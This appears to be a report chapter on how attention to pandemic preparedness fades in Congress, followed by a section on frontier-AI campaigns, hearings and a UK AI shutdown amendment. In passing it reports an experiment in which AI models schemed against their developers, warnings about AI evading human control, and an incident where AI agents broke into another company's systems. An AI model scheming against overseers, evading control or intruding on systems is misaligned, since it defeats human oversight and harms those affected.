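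Downs thought this cycle applied mainly to problems that harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many or powerful people, and are not exciting in themselves. Pandemics fit this description only partly. COVID-19 disrupted nearly everyone's life, but interest in preventing another pandemic still faded. Critics object that Downs neglected how one issue can raise or suppress attention to another.

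Hogwood (1985) tested part of Downs's theory by comparing public concern with the creation and reorganisation of American government agencies. This activity peaked when concern was greatest or immediately afterwards, which supports Downs's point that governments build institutions while people are alarmed.

Public health bodies call the same pattern "panic and neglect", a phrase used in the title of the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness's *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017). The World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017) reports that the group, which the Bank had set up, found most countries still unprepared and spending too little. Downs was writing about the public, whereas "neglect" here mostly refers to budgets, which can shrink even while officials remain worried.

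### President Bush and the history of the 1918 flu

In the summer of 2005, President George W. Bush took *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic, on holiday to his ranch in Texas. ABC News' *George W. Bush in 2005* tells the story as two of his advisers remembered it. Back in Washington, Bush gave the book to Fran Townsend, his homeland security adviser, and told her that such a pandemic happened every hundred years and the country needed a strategy. Townsend was already busy with terrorism, hurricanes and wildfires, but Bush told her, "It may not happen on our watch, but the nation needs the plan."

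Other officials also had doubts at first. Tom Bossert, who worked in the Bush White House, recalled that they changed their minds partly because most of them had been in government during the attacks of 11 September 2001 and no longer dismissed unlikely disasters. On 1 November 2005 Bush presented the strategy at the National Institutes of Health. He warned that a pandemic would cause shortages of syringes, hospital beds, masks and protective equipment, and said the country needed to be able to quickly make enough new vaccine for every American. The White House's *Safeguarding America Against Pandemic Influenza* (2005) lists the funding request to Congress as $7.1 billion.

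The story depends on what advisers recalled almost fifteen years later, but it is more specific than the one about President Clinton and *The Cobra Event*, because Townsend received both the book and the order to write a plan. Work on pandemic preparedness was already under way, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) shows that the administration had asked for $100 million for pandemic vaccine supply in February 2003 and again a year later. In October 2004 the country lost half of its injectable seasonal flu vaccine to a production failure at one plant, which drew attention to how fragile the supply was. By July 2005 the administration had asked for another $270 million for the coming year.

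The book may help explain why the request grew so much. The Department of Health and Human Services was to receive $3.2 billion of the $7.1 billion in the first year, about 12 times what the administration had wanted in July. But between July and November, bird flu also reached Europe and Hurricane Katrina exposed how badly the government could handle a disaster. Former officials quoted in ABC News' *'They didn't run the plays'* credit the plan to bird flu, the 2001 attacks and Katrina together. Reading the book probably made Bush more willing to listen to warnings he was already getting.

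Congress granted $3.8 billion in December 2005 and another $2.3 billion the following June. It did not grant the $1.2 billion Bush had wanted for the third year.

### How quickly attention faded

The fading can be expressed as a half-life, the time it takes for attention to fall by half. If attention falls by the same proportion each year, then:

half-life = years since the peak × ln 2 ÷ ln (peak ÷ later level)

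Congress held 20 hearings on infectious diseases in 2005, during the bird flu outbreak, and two in 2008. Taking 2005 as the peak, attention halved about every 11 months (3 × 0.693 ÷ 2.303 = 0.9 years). But the 2008 count is small, and chance or a busy committee chair could easily have made it one or five, which would give a halving time of 8 or 18 months. The decline also may not have been steady.

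The half-life formula can be misleading when applied to funding. The health department's funding for pandemic flu was $50 million in fiscal year 2004, $182 million in 2005, $5,683 million in 2006 and $100 million in 2007. The fall after 2006 implies a half-life of two months. But the 2006 total includes $2,300 million that Congress granted in June 2006 and that the administration had originally requested for 2007. Counting that money in 2007 changes the totals to $3,383 million for 2006 and $2,400 million for 2007, which implies a half-life of two years.

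Hearings can also continue after interest has faded. The Hill's *As Ebola attention fades, lawmakers beg for spotlight* reported that Congress held five hearings on Ebola soon after the November 2014 midterm elections, four of them in one week. The rooms were half empty and the press had mostly stopped covering the subject, but a count of hearings would have shown attention to Ebola near its peak.

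### What was left of the flu plan in 2020

Some of the money had lasting results. By 2014, the United States could make much more of its own flu vaccine than a decade earlier. In Roll Call's *Congress Targeting the Flu With Investments, Technology* (2014), Richard Hamburg of the Trust for America's Health, which campaigns for public health funding, attributed this to large investments by Congress. The plan's website was still in use in 2020, and Townsend said that officials responding to COVID-19 were working from what earlier governments had left them.

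Other parts had lapsed. The cabinet-level exercises stopped after about three years, and the government never finished some of the plan's larger projects. In 2009 officials handed out most of the masks in the national stockpile during the H1N1 flu pandemic, and they had not replaced them when COVID-19 arrived. An update to the plan was due by the end of 2016, but Pink Sheet's *Flu Hunters* (2017) reported that a House committee was still looking for it the following April. Former officials also complained that the Trump administration did not follow the plans it had inherited. The written plan lasted fifteen years, but it did not ensure that there were supplies or that anyone would use it.

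### Emergency money from anthrax to Zika

| Outbreak | Request to Congress | What Congress granted | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | About $1.5 billion | Nearly $3 billion | Annual preparedness grants to states fell from about $940 million in 2002 to about $675 million in 2019 |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2005 | $7.1 billion over three years | $6.1 billion | Congress provided $100 million for 2007 |
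| H1N1 flu, 2009 | $1.5 billion at first, then more | Up to $7.65 billion | Preparedness funding declined again |
| Ebola, 2014 | $6.2 billion | More than $5 billion | Officials moved $510 million to Zika |
| Zika, 2016 | $1.89 billion | $1.1 billion | The money arrived seven months after the request |

Congress was usually generous once an outbreak had begun. It acted on H1N1 in the same month that the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Lister and Redhead, 2009) dates that declaration to 11 June 2009. Roll Call's *Congress Has Thin Legislative Record on Combating Disease Outbreaks* (2014) reports that funding rose again after H1N1 and then fell. According to Field, the preparedness budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, halved between 2011 and 2021.

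The Ebola and Zika funding requests show how much politics can matter. *Lame duck session opens with Senate Ebola hearing* (Serebrov, 2014) puts the Ebola request at $6.2 billion, and KFF's *The Status of Funding for Zika* reports that Congress quickly approved most of it. Zika caused severe birth defects and was spreading in Florida and Puerto Rico, yet Congress took from February to September 2016 to grant a much smaller sum.

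Both parties wanted to pay for the Zika response but disagreed over the terms. Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding* reports that the compromise bill would have kept some of the money from clinics linked to Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, and taken $750 million from other funds, most of it meant for President Obama's health care law. The Senate failed three times to end debate on the bill. Republicans also thought the administration's request was padded, for instance with $246 million for Puerto Rico's Medicaid programme, as PBS's *3 months later, Congress ready to act on Obama's call* reported. In the meantime, the administration paid for most of the work with money left over from the Ebola response.

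Budget rules also make preparedness money temporary. Congress can exempt emergency spending from its annual limits, while regular spending has to compete with everything else under those limits. Most of the bird flu money went through a health department account intended for one-time or short-term activities. When the emergency ended, Congress had no permanent programme of that size to renew. In 2007, Bush vetoed two bills that contained hundreds of millions of dollars for pandemic flu because he objected to other parts of them. His administration still wanted $1.19 billion for 2008, but as regular spending.

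### After COVID-19

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, so it was a far larger focusing event than any in Birkland's studies. President Biden tried several times to secure lasting funding for pandemic preparedness. In March 2021 he proposed $30 billion over four years. That September his science adviser, Eric Lander, presented a $65 billion plan spanning seven to ten years and compared it with the Apollo programme. In March 2022 Biden asked for about $82 billion over five years for the health department, but Congress enacted none of the three proposals.

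The first proposal got furthest. In November 2021 the House passed Biden's large social spending bill with about $3 billion for pandemic preparedness, a tenth of the original sum, but the Senate never passed it. Congress could not agree on money for COVID-19 either. In March 2022 leaders removed $15.6 billion for it from a spending bill because House Democrats objected to taking some of the money from funds promised to their states. A smaller Senate deal stalled over border policy. In 2023 Congress took back about $27 billion in unspent COVID-19 money as part of a deal to raise the federal debt limit.

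Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group, spent these years lobbying for the $30 billion. Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former congressional staffer, ran it, and most of its money came from his brother Sam, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The group hired lobbyists and acquired a townhouse near the Capitol for meetings. About $12 million of Sam Bankman-Fried's money also went to a California ballot measure on pandemic prevention, which its backers postponed and then dropped. More than $11 million supported Carrick Flynn, a biosecurity researcher who ran for Congress in Oregon and lost the Democratic primary in May 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and the group lost its funding.

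Guarding Against Pandemics had money, access and a specific request, and the public had recent experience of the danger, but the group still did not get the funding it wanted. It may have helped keep preparedness in early versions of the House bill, but the White House had proposed the same sum, so nobody can separate the group's influence from the president's. The bill also had to satisfy nearly every Democrat in the Senate, and preparedness had few defenders willing to give up another programme for it.

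A cheaper law did pass in December 2022, when Congress included the PREVENT Pandemics Act, by Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, in the annual spending law. The act created a White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and required the Senate to confirm future CDC directors. Murray and Burr's committee had also approved an independent commission on COVID-19, like the one that investigated the September 11 attacks, but the final law left it out. Carlin had hoped such a commission would explain why Congress had done so little in response to so many warnings.

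The main federal preparedness law, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, dates from 2006. Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019, but let several of its authorisations expire in September 2023. Congressional leaders included a renewal in a spending deal in December 2024, then dropped it with most of the deal's other contents after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the bill. A programme can continue after its authorisation expires if Congress keeps paying for it, but members lose a regular occasion to examine it.

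Congress still paid attention to COVID-19 itself. According to Rev's hearing transcript, *House Committee on Pandemic Preparedness 11/14/24* (2024), a House select subcommittee held 25 hearings in two years and sent 118 investigative letters. That one panel held more than 12 hearings a year, while Congress as a whole had averaged 6.7 before the pandemic. Much of the subcommittee's work concerned where the virus came from and who was to blame for the response, subjects on which the parties strongly disagreed.

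### Preparedness in 2025 and 2026

Trump began withdrawing the United States from the WHO on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. In May 2025 the other members adopted a pandemic agreement after more than three years of negotiation. It commits them to better surveillance and fairer access to vaccines, but countries cannot ratify it until they agree on an annex about sharing virus samples and the products that companies develop from them.

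International funding was also uncertain. The Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, pays for surveillance and laboratories in poorer countries. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) reported that the fund had pledges of $1 billion towards a goal of $2 billion, but $667 million of that was from the United States and might never arrive. Without the American money, pledges would have covered a sixth of the goal. In December, G20 HLIP's *Closing the Deal* (2025), by a panel advising the G20 governments, still recommended that those governments strengthen the fund.

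The Trump administration left the new White House pandemic office without staff. Gerald Parker, who led work on biosecurity at the National Security Council, resigned in July 2025. In August the health department began winding down 22 vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million that used mRNA, the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. Susan Monarez, the first CDC director to need Senate approval under the 2022 law, lost her job about four weeks after the Senate confirmed her.

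The administration's 2026 budget proposed deep cuts to the CDC and an end to federal grants that help hospitals prepare for emergencies. Members of Congress were more willing to protect an existing budget than they had been to create a new one, and they rejected much of the proposed CDC cut in the spending law they passed in early 2026.

### Whether voters reward prevention

Legislators may neglect preparedness because it wins them no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with data on more than 3,000 American counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated federal spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. In simplified form, they estimated:

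vote share of the president's party = A × relief + B × preparedness + C × damage + D × previous vote share + the county's usual tendency + national conditions that year

Relief spending had a clearly positive effect on the vote for the president's party. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and not distinguishable from zero. The upper end of its 95 per cent interval implies that the same increase in preparedness spending would have gained at most about 0.1 points. The government's spending matched these incentives. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

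Healy and Malhotra then estimated what voters were losing. An extra dollar of preparedness reduced disaster damage by about $7.37 over the next four years. They assumed that the benefit declined as flood walls and equipment aged and that future money is worth less than money now, so each four-year period counted for about two thirds as much as the one before. The total came to about $15. This figure is well known but uncertain, as the standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average, and the next project the government funds may be less useful than those it has already paid for.

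Voters ignored preparedness even when a project began and ended within one president's term, so delay is probably not the main reason, despite the title's reference to short-sighted voters. They also ignored relief that went to local governments, for example to clear debris, and rewarded only direct payments to individuals. Pandemic preparedness consists almost entirely of shared goods such as laboratories and stockpiles, so on this evidence it would win few votes even if its benefits came quickly.

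None of the preparedness spending in the study was for pandemics. Healy and Malhotra counted one health department account as relief rather than preparedness, and that account later received most of the bird flu money. They also studied presidential elections, and a member of Congress may be able to claim credit for a local project in ways a president cannot.

Survey findings are more hopeful. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that voters value preparedness more than legislators assume. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, who found that opposition to preparedness spending comes from a lack of information about its advantages, not a lack of disaster experience. Both results are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's,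 since voters may favour flood walls in a survey without knowing who built them.

### Fatigue, party conflict and competition for money

Fatigue may explain why the public stopped thinking about COVID-19, but not why the select subcommittee kept holding hearings on it. Party conflict explains more, since it turned those hearings towards blame and had earlier delayed the Zika funding by months. But it is not a full explanation, because preparedness funding also fell after bird flu and H1N1, when the parties were much less divided over the disease itself.

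Competition for money fits more of the cases. Congress provided billions when it could treat an outbreak as an emergency, but refused smaller or more gradual funding when preparedness had to compete with other programmes. The PREVENT Pandemics Act passed because it mostly changed powers and offices at little cost. Based on her reading of the 167 hearings, Carlin thinks the government already had most of the legal authority it needed before COVID-19 but lacked the funding to use it.

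The incentives Healy and Malhotra found would make this competition harder to win, because a legislator choosing between a stockpile and a payment to constituents has an electoral reason to choose the payment.

### What has kept preparedness going

Standing agencies have the best record of maintaining preparedness after attention fades. The 2006 preparedness law created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that have no ordinary market. BARDA funded Zika vaccines in 2016. Because it already existed when COVID-19 emerged, it could sign vaccine contracts within weeks of the outbreak. It had specialised staff, regular funding and companies that wanted its contracts, so it had defenders even when few people were thinking about pandemics. The White House pandemic office had existed for only about eighteen months when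 Trump returned to office, and it had no comparable group of defenders.

Multi-year funds protect a programme from the annual competition for money. In 2004 Congress gave Project BioShield $5.6 billion to buy medicines against biological and other attacks over the next ten years. Companies were more willing to develop these medicines because they knew the government could pay for them. But later Congresses moved some of the money to other purposes, and after the fund expired, BioShield had to seek new money every year. President Bush's request for three years of flu funding would have given preparedness similar protection, but Congress chose to pay for one year at a time.

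Mandatory reports are a cheaper but weaker way to keep policymakers' attention on pandemics. When Congress granted the first bird flu money, it told the health department to report twice a year on how it was spending it. The administration's flu strategy also contained more than 300 activities tied to benchmarks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress to ask President for update on National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza*, two House Democrats, Nita Lowey and Rahm Emanuel, used these benchmarks to seek a progress report from President Bush. With benchmarks, a member of Congress can ask about a particular missed deadline without waiting for an outbreak. But someone has to keep asking, and in 2016 the government let the deadline for its own update pass. Britain's Climate Change Committee provides stronger oversight because it is independent and ministers must respond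 to it.

Bossert thought that preparedness needs a yearly budget, institutions that outlast any one administration, and experienced leaders, and that a change of president can disrupt all three. Carlin wants Congress to hold hearings on infectious diseases at a steady rate, even when they are not in the news. Members could do that without a new law. But several committees whose work the pandemic later disrupted, including the Senate banking committee, had held no hearings on the subject in the 25 years before it.

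## Briefings and campaigns on frontier AI, 2023 to mid-2026

In early 2023, campaigners worried about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) had no disaster comparable to the past outbreaks that pandemic experts could remind Congress of. But many people had tried ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, and several leading AI scientists were willing to say publicly that the technology frightened them.

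### The letters, hearings and forums of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No major company did. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement didn't commit signatories to any specific action, which made it easier for rival companies and their critics to sign it.

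Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He suggested that a federal agency license the most capable models. The subcommittee held six "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted the testimony into themes and found three ideas that company representatives put forward and senators took up: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop it, and American companies had to stay ahead.

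Senators did not always repeat the witnesses' caution. Altman hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer but admitted that OpenAI's systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he said of a pause, one of the main remedies, "I don't think it's going to happen." He and the Republican Josh Hawley did propose a licensing system that September.

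Leach concludes that the industry shaped how senators understood AI. The quotations are consistent with that, but Leach does not count how often each idea came up or show what the senators believed beforehand. Leach also classes ten of 16 participants as industry representatives but gives the number of witnesses as 21, so the industry's share could have been anywhere from about half to nearly two thirds. Leach lists Bengio as partly industry, although Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause.

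Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators, executives, researchers and campaigners between September and December 2023. At the first, he asked who thought the government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The following May, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that recommended spending $32 billion a year on AI research and left committees to write any rules. The forums are good evidence of attention because they took up much of a powerful senator's time. The show of hands is much weaker evidence of a position because, as with the House's endorsement of emissions limits in 2007, nobody had to accept a particular rule or its cost.

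### Fifty to seventy meetings with congressional staff

While senators were hearing from chief executives, Orpheus, an advocate working with CAIS, was emailing the congressional staff who handled technology policy. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes the 50 to 70 meetings Orpheus held in May and June 2023. Most were with junior legislative staff, who asked basic questions, such as what a large language model was, and seemed grateful that someone would answer them.

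Many staffers found extinction plausible and some were already worried, although Orpheus had expected them to dismiss it as science fiction. But they did not plan to work on it or expect their member of Congress to do so. About one office in ten was considering introducing a bill or helping to lead someone else's. Orpheus met about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance legislation, roughly one for every 15 meetings. They may have cared before the meetings, and Orpheus thinks finding them was probably the most useful result of the trip.

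Staffers often asked for draft legislation, but Orpheus had brought ideas for a licensing system and was writing a response of more than 20 pages to a government consultation. Next time, Orpheus would bring a draft bill and a one-page summary, which is closer to what Zelizer gave legislators in his briefings on veterans bills. The meetings are weak evidence of how staff would react to a briefing about AI escaping human control, because Orpheus usually mentioned that danger only in a longer list.

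Surveys provide broader but less detailed evidence. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and 2023, before and after the public excitement over ChatGPT. These officials do not write national rules for frontier models. Many felt poorly informed about AI. Most supported government oversight, and the share of Republican officials who supported regulation rose to a majority between the two surveys.

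### What ControlAI tells legislators

ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, has taken briefings much further. It warns legislators directly that superintelligence, hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at essentially every intellectual task, could cause human extinction. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how the group did this in Britain between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third of the people García Martínez briefed were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

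García Martínez first looked for legislators with an interest in AI, then began writing to others without an introduction. More of them agreed to meet than expected. An MP typically has three to five staff, who mostly handle constituents' problems, so a free 45-minute briefing was useful to the office. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the legislators were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

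The briefings relied heavily on the 2023 statement. A legislator would ask for proof if García Martínez, a stranger, simply claimed that AI could cause extinction. The claim was harder to dismiss when the statement's signatories included Nobel laureates and the heads of the main AI companies. García Martínez then explained that developers train AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and so do not fully understand how the systems work. The briefings also described an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers, and compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe.

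ControlAI also brought to its briefings newspaper articles and a YouGov poll in which 87 per cent of Britons wanted developers to prove that AI systems were safe before releasing them. The briefings therefore combined expert information with evidence about voters, which the experiments on state legislators had tested separately. A trial of the whole package could show whether it worked, but not which part had persuaded anyone.

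The briefings ended with a request for legislators to publicly support a campaign that acknowledged AI as an extinction risk and called for targeted regulation of the most powerful systems. By May 2025, one in three had done so.

### The campaign's figures

Andrea Miotti (2026) gives later results, most of them for the period from December 2024 to January 2026.

| ControlAI's figure | What it does not show |
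|---|---|
| About one in two UK lawmakers briefed went on to support the campaign | How many would have signed if someone had only asked them |
| More than 110 UK lawmakers supported it | How many would vote for a particular law |
| 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices briefed by March 2026 | How many could still describe the risk a month later |
| More than 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers, from over 30,000 people | Whether anyone in the offices read them |
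| Two debates in the House of Lords | Whether peers would have raised the subject anyway |
| A series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament | How much of the credit belongs to ControlAI |

The success rate rose from a third to a half, perhaps because ControlAI improved its pitch. García Martínez advised keeping about 80 per cent of it constant and experimenting with the rest. But legislators who had hesitated in early 2025 also had longer to sign, and each new name gave colleagues another cue to sign. The two figures may also refer to different commitments. García Martínez wrote of support for a statement about extinction and regulation, while Miotti describes the 110 as lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security.

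Some supporters may also have signed without a briefing. By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany. If the total of 279 includes them, fewer than 180 of those briefed were British, and a 50 per cent success rate would have produced fewer than 90 supporters. In that case, either at least 20 of the 110 supporters signed without a briefing, or the real success rate was closer to 60 per cent.

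Senders averaged about five messages each, so the 160,000 messages came from far fewer people. ControlAI later put the total at more than 195,000 messages. If many used similar wording, staff probably gave them less weight than personal letters.

There is direct evidence that the campaign influenced at least one speech. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare a speech on superintelligence. He quoted a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about AI systems that might evade human control. Another peer used the same quotation later that month, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. But one speaker in a debate on 29 January, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), had co-chaired the parliamentary group on AI for nine years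 and could have spoken at length without a campaign's help.

Miotti claims that ControlAI's work led to the Canadian hearings but does not say how the committees decided to hold them, and legislatures have their own reasons for taking up a subject. The witnesses included Miotti, ControlAI's Connor Leahy and representatives of the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also warns of extinction.

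### How many signatures the briefings caused

Writing to everyone reduced selection bias but did not remove it, because legislators still decided whether to spend 45 minutes on AI. Signing also did not oblige them to introduce a bill, vote for one or spend any money.

Suppose ControlAI invites 200 of 400 legislators, chosen at random, to a briefing and emails all 400 asking them to sign in support of its campaign. Of the 200 invited, 100 accept the briefing, and 50 of them sign. Five of the 100 who decline also sign. ControlAI can report that half of the legislators it briefed support its campaign.

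The 200 people who are not invited should include about 100 who would have accepted an invitation. The share of those 100 who sign after getting only the email could be about 5 per cent, a little below the rate at which Zelizer's unbriefed legislators cosponsored veterans bills. A rate of 40 per cent would match the share of Harvard undergraduates who agreed with the 2023 statement in a 2024 survey, though signing publicly probably takes more conviction than answering anonymously.

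| Share of would-be attenders who sign without a briefing | Signatures from 200 uninvited legislators | Signatures from 200 invited legislators | Intention-to-treat effect | Effect on those who attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 55 | 22.5 points | 45 points |
| 20% | 25 | 55 | 15 points | 30 points |
| 40% | 45 | 55 | 5 points | 10 points |

The briefings caused 45 of the 50 attendees' signatures in the first case and only 10 in the last, but the published success rate would be the same. In the last case, the difference between the groups would also be hard to distinguish from chance, since chance alone could easily move it by four points. Without the email, nobody in the uninvited group would have had a statement to sign, and the measured effect of the briefing would include the effect of being asked to sign.

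ControlAI could run a similar test with little extra work. It already intends to contact every legislator in a country, so it could randomize the order and compare the legislators it had contacted with those it had not yet reached.

### The Harvard audience

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, MIRI's president and co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the talk, with matched answers from 89 people. Agreement with the 2023 statement that AI extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93 per cent to 96 per cent.

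These percentages correspond to about 83 people before and 85 after. Only six had not agreed at the start, so the talk could not have raised agreement by more than seven points. The people who came to hear Soares were already more likely to agree than American voters, 70 per cent of whom supported the same statement in a 2023 poll.

Other answers changed more. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent, and the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from about 51 to 57 per cent. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The survey had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree, even anonymously.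 Still, campaigners who want to change minds would do better with newcomers, which supports ControlAI's approach of writing to legislators who have never shown an interest in AI.

### The British shutdown amendment

In 2026 ControlAI put a more definite request to British legislators, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that it worked on with Alex Sobel, a Labour MP. The bill updates the rules for protecting essential computer networks. The amendment would have allowed ministers to take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

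Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) contains the full text of a proposal for emergency shutdowns. The proposal would have allowed a shutdown only if an AI system had caused or contributed to a failure in an important network and that failure posed a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and rehearse a shutdown. Ministers would have had seven days to explain any shutdown to Parliament, and operators could have challenged some of the emergency measures in the High Court.

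The shutdown power in the UK AI kill switch amendment applied to AI systems in general. The amendment defined superintelligence only in a list of dangers that ministers would have to cover in a report every six months. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment could have been the first law anywhere to define superintelligence.

Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs backed the amendment, including the Conservative former science minister George Freeman and Labour's John McDonnell. The campaign had 110 supporters, but the peers and members of the devolved legislatures among them could not sign a Commons amendment. If about a third of the supporters were MPs, as among the people briefed up to May 2025, about 37 could have signed and at most 30 per cent of them did.

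The Commons debated the amendment along with many others on 16 June 2026. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments MPs voted on that day, and Sobel's was not one of them. The campaign had won a place on the agenda and some public commitments, but no MP had to vote for or against the shutdown power.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the Lords, as TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports. The government rejected it. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by a software executive, summarises the government's reasons, which were that Britain could not simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them abroad.

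On 19 October the government tabled a narrower amendment of its own to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Lords added a clause on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and the bill returned to the Commons. Miller, in *Cyber security*, explains that ministers could gather information when an incident resulted from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, and considers this too weak. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, sees the government's proposal as a very broad power to inspect companies anywhere in the world. The clause addresses one of ControlAI's main concerns, but Miller attributes it to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

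Sobel went further in September with a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers sent a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, but the government refused. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says that the bill's next debate is scheduled for 13 November and that private members' bills rarely become law. The letter had more support than the June amendment, but the July incident came between them, so the increase cannot be credited to briefings alone.

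### How the industry answered

British MPs and their staff told García Martínez that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits. In Washington, companies also challenged the warnings. Politico reported in 2024 on a loose campaign by IBM, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. They argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

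The two leaders of the House's AI task force had become sceptical of strict rules by then. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had said in 2023 that AI "freaked" him out and had called for regulation. A year later he told Politico that fear of frontier models was not enough reason to legislate, and that he needed to know what harm a law was meant to prevent. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He said that AI's dangers did not include "an army of evil robots" and that his colleagues had become more realistic about the technology. He called licensing "the wrong path".

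The timing suggests that lobbying mattered, but Politico's report cannot show what Lieu or Obernolte would have thought without the lobbying. In the spring of 2023, congressional staff had already asked Orpheus how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China, so the companies may have strengthened doubts that legislators already had. Philanthropic funders worried about catastrophic AI had also sought influence by paying for fellows to work in congressional offices.

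Lieu's objection is difficult for campaigners. A legislator can learn from the 2023 statement which famous people are worried, but not which harm Congress should prevent or how. Sobel's amendment did specify an emergency and a power to deal with it, and the British government rejected that specific proposal. The innovation argument is stronger against rules that also burden small developers than against rules limited to the richest companies. The argument about China depends on the assumption that American restraint would not lead to Chinese restraint. ControlAI tries to answer it by seeking a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which requires far more cooperation than any national safety rule.

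By 2025 AI companies and their investors were also spending money on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposed strict state rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. The industry was divided, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supported AI regulation. Legislators could see that their positions on frontier AI might now gain or lose them campaign money, and a one-page briefing does not change that incentive.

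### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics of AI companies instead object that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, fraud and invasions of privacy. Leach argues that senators' interest in AI's speculative future let them neglect such harms.

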